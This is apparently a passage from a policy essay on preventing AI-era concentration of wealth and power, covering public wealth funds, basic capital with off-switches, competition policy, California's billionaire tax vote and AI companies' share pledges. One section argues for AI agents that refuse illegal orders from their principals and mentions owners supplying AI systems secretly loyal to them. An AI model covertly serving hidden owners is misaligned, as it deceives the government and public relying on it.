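Philanthropy could in principle last indefinitely. Trammell and Ho imagine owners who need one another's cooperation and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't give to the public every year. But the owners could renegotiate this whenever they liked, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

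A wealth fund has an advantage over a tax if companies can move abroad. A company that leaves the country may escape the tax that pays for a basic income, but a fund that owns shares in the company still receives its portion of any dividends.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to buy shares for people instead of leaving them to buy their own with a basic income. People may save too little, widely held capital may protect everyone from a dominant owner, and the state may be able to invest or install switches more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

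Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's. Otherwise ownership could become concentrated, as it did in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and a few investors built up large stakes. However, a ban on selling would also prevent a parent from using the shares to pay for an urgent operation.

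A capital tax that funds a basic income can produce the same incomes as basic capital, but the owners keep the capital and have a reason to oppose the payments. They might lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. If profits grew 25% a year and payments grew 20%, the public's share of profits would fall by more than half in 20 years.

### If a later government turns hostile

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and a public scheme holds half its machines. A new government wants to punish cities that voted against it.

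If the scheme is a sovereign wealth fund, the government replaces the managers and stops the payments to those cities. It also controls half the votes in every company, so it may be able to cut off the cities' electricity. The residents can go to court or wait for the next election, but they own none of the shares themselves.

If each adult instead owns an equal share of the machines and can switch that share off, the government has to deal with 10 million owners. If 3 million of them switch theirs off, the country loses up to 15% of its output until the government gives way. The owners can then switch their machines back on, much as strikers return to work.

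The switches would create dangers of their own, which Trammell and Ho acknowledge could be immense. A foreign enemy who hacked them could stop half the economy, and some of the machines might supply hospitals. The government could also weaken citizens' control by jamming the signals, arresting the organisers, or waiting. If the number of machines doubled in three years and none of the new ones had switches, citizens would control a quarter instead of half.

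Individual ownership with switches would therefore protect people better from a hostile government, as long as the law covered new machines. A fund could better restrain private owners because it could vote half the shares as a block, while millions of small shareholders rarely act together.

### Rival suppliers and public computers

Competition policy addresses the third condition. To prevent the overcharging in Carvalho's scenario, regulators could block mergers, punish price-fixing and require cloud companies to rent chips to competitors on the same terms as to their own divisions.

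Competition also has drawbacks. Several companies would pay to train similar models, and each would be under pressure to hand decisions to AI before its rivals did. Competition would also do little about concentrated ownership, since the same twenty families could hold shares in every company. The owners' most effective argument against competition would probably be that their country needs one strong company to beat a foreign rival.

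The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed almost the opposite, which Trammell and Patel mention as an extreme way to let the public invest. Countries at the frontier would merge their AI developers into a few publicly traded companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. Ordinary people could then buy shares in the most profitable part of the economy, but much of the third condition would already be met.

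Public computing capacity would give universities, small firms and critics of the owners somewhere to run AI if every private supplier refused them. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has about 5,400 AI chips, which is enough for serious research, but large AI companies have hundreds of thousands. A public system big enough to help run a country without the owners' help would cost many billions of dollars, and the owners could still stop it if they controlled the supply of replacement chips or electricity.

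### AI that obeys the law

A government could also require its AI systems to put the law above any individual's orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. If a minister told the tax office's AI to investigate only journalists, a system designed this way would refuse, as an honest official would.

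This measure works against the fourth condition by making it harder for the owners to capture a government through a few officials. It also means that collecting a tax passed by parliament doesn't depend on a loyal minister. The drawback would be greatest in an emergency, when the law may be unclear and a refusal could be dangerous.

The owners could get around the rule by changing the law or by supplying a system that was secretly loyal to them. The rule would therefore need the early inspections described in the previous section, and a court whose rulings the AI had to accept. Even then, it would not protect people from an unjust law that parliament had properly passed.

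### Insurance against losing all the jobs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that people insure themselves against machines taking most jobs. One way would be to split a $100 share in a broad investment fund into two tickets. The first would become a whole share if fewer than 20% of adults had jobs in 2050, and the second would become a whole share otherwise. If investors thought the first outcome had a 10% chance, the first ticket might cost about $10, or somewhat more if they expected shares to be especially valuable in that case.

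If machines took the jobs, someone who had bought 100 of the first tickets for $1,000 would own 100 shares just as capital became almost the only source of income. Rich investors might be glad to hold the second tickets, since they would have plenty of other capital in that case. The tickets would spread ownership without a tax, but only among people who can afford them, unless the state buys them for everyone. They also depend on courts making the owners hand over the shares when the owners have the most power to refuse.

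### California's billionaire tax

The largest recent test of a wealth tax, California's Proposition 40, failed. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth over $1 billion. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that 52% of voters rejected it in the 2026 midterm elections. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature can't override the ban, so removing it would take another statewide vote.

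According to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*, about 80 donors gave more than $333 million to the campaign against the tax. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, or about 0.04% of his estimated $260 billion. A 5% tax on his fortune would be $13 billion, although Brin had moved to Nevada before the cutoff date for owing it. The campaign's advertisements featured emergency workers because its organisers knew voters had little sympathy for billionaires.

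This is evidence that very rich people can cheaply outspend their opponents, in this case by ten to one. But they also had allies, including the governor, the teachers' association and the medical association, and almost half of voters still supported the tax. Voters in Washington and Colorado could still tax the rich against their wishes. In the same elections, WFTV reports, Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million and Colorado's adopted an 8.4% rate.

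Income taxes reach only a small part of the largest fortunes, because shares can rise in value for decades before anyone sells them. Economists who supported California's Prop. 40, a proposed wealth tax on billionaires, calculated that billionaires' state income tax between 2019 and 2025 came to 1.6% of their $1.4 trillion gain, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*.

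The vote also offers some evidence about whether billionaires leave to avoid a tax. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that departing billionaires had already put $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. The study estimated that the tax might raise $30 billion, not the $100 billion its supporters expected. According to Head Topics' *California billionaires tax fails*, the state's Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions but later reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year.

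But these billionaires moved their homes, not their data centres, because the tax depended on where the owner lived. Leaving a state is also much easier than leaving a country. *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, by Dolan and Iyer, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom preferred a national tax. The United States already taxes its citizens' income wherever they live, so a national wealth tax could be harder to escape than a state one.

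### Public funds and children's accounts

AI companies have proposed voluntarily sharing some of their wealth. OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a reported offer by OpenAI to donate 1% to 5% of its shares to start such a fund.

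In a version from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, six of the largest AI companies would each give the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these shares at about $800 billion, or roughly $2,400 for each American. A fund that paid out 4% a year would therefore give each American less than $100 a year. Hill and Menke's main objection is that the government would gradually sell the shares. If it sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion in a decade but have no shares left, whereas Norway's fund is permanent.

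Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a much larger fund, which would hold 50% of the major AI companies, worth about $7 trillion. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that these companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. A 50% stake, unlike a 5% stake, could also let the government direct the companies.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. A small public stake could help the companies' owners, because a government that depended on AI dividends would lose money by restraining the companies that paid them.

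Anthropic announced a fund of its own in October 2026. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the company would contribute 5% of its shares if shareholders agreed. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline not yet announced. The fund would be an entity within the company, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has not yet decided how it will be governed or who will benefit. For now, the fund belongs at the philanthropy end of Trammell and Ho's ordering.

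Elon Musk replied that companies should give shares directly to the public, and promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. The National values the promise at $10.7 billion, or about $146 per child. This is closer to basic capital, but the amount is very small, and Musk gave no details.

Musk's gift could go through the Trump Accounts programme, which Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born between 2025 and 2028, and families and donors can add more. The National reports that the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. If investments earned 25% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $55,000 in 18 years. A billionaire's fortune would grow just as fast, so the accounts could make children much better off without changing who owned most of the economy. Children can withdraw the money from age 18,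 so some of the capital might soon return to richer investors.

### The danger of a stronger state

A serious objection to several of these measures, particularly large public stakes and permits for robots, is that a government strong enough to overrule twenty families might be too strong for anyone else to overrule. If a president appointed the board of a fund with half the votes in every leading AI company, he could direct both the economy and the army. If he then ignored an election, power would have passed from the families to him rather than to voters.

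Large state holdings are plausible. In June 2026, President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Trammell and Patel point out that state ownership needn't mean central planning, since competing AI-run companies could still make daily decisions. This answers the worry about efficiency but doesn't settle who could replace the people or AI systems in charge.

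A government could reduce the danger by holding shares that pay dividends but carry no votes. The president would then gain no power over the companies, but the families would keep all their votes. If the shares carried votes, citizens could cast them directly, though most would probably ask an AI adviser how to vote, and the companies' owners might supply that adviser. Giving shares to individuals avoids putting them under one official's control, but someone still has to enforce the ban on selling them.

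The order in which a legislature acts could matter as much as the measures it chooses. If it buys half of every AI company before restricting the government's own AI, the next president could block the restrictions and keep the stakes. Taking a large stake would be much less risky if the legislature first required official AI systems to obey the law, gave independent inspectors access to them, and put the fund's payments beyond a president's control.
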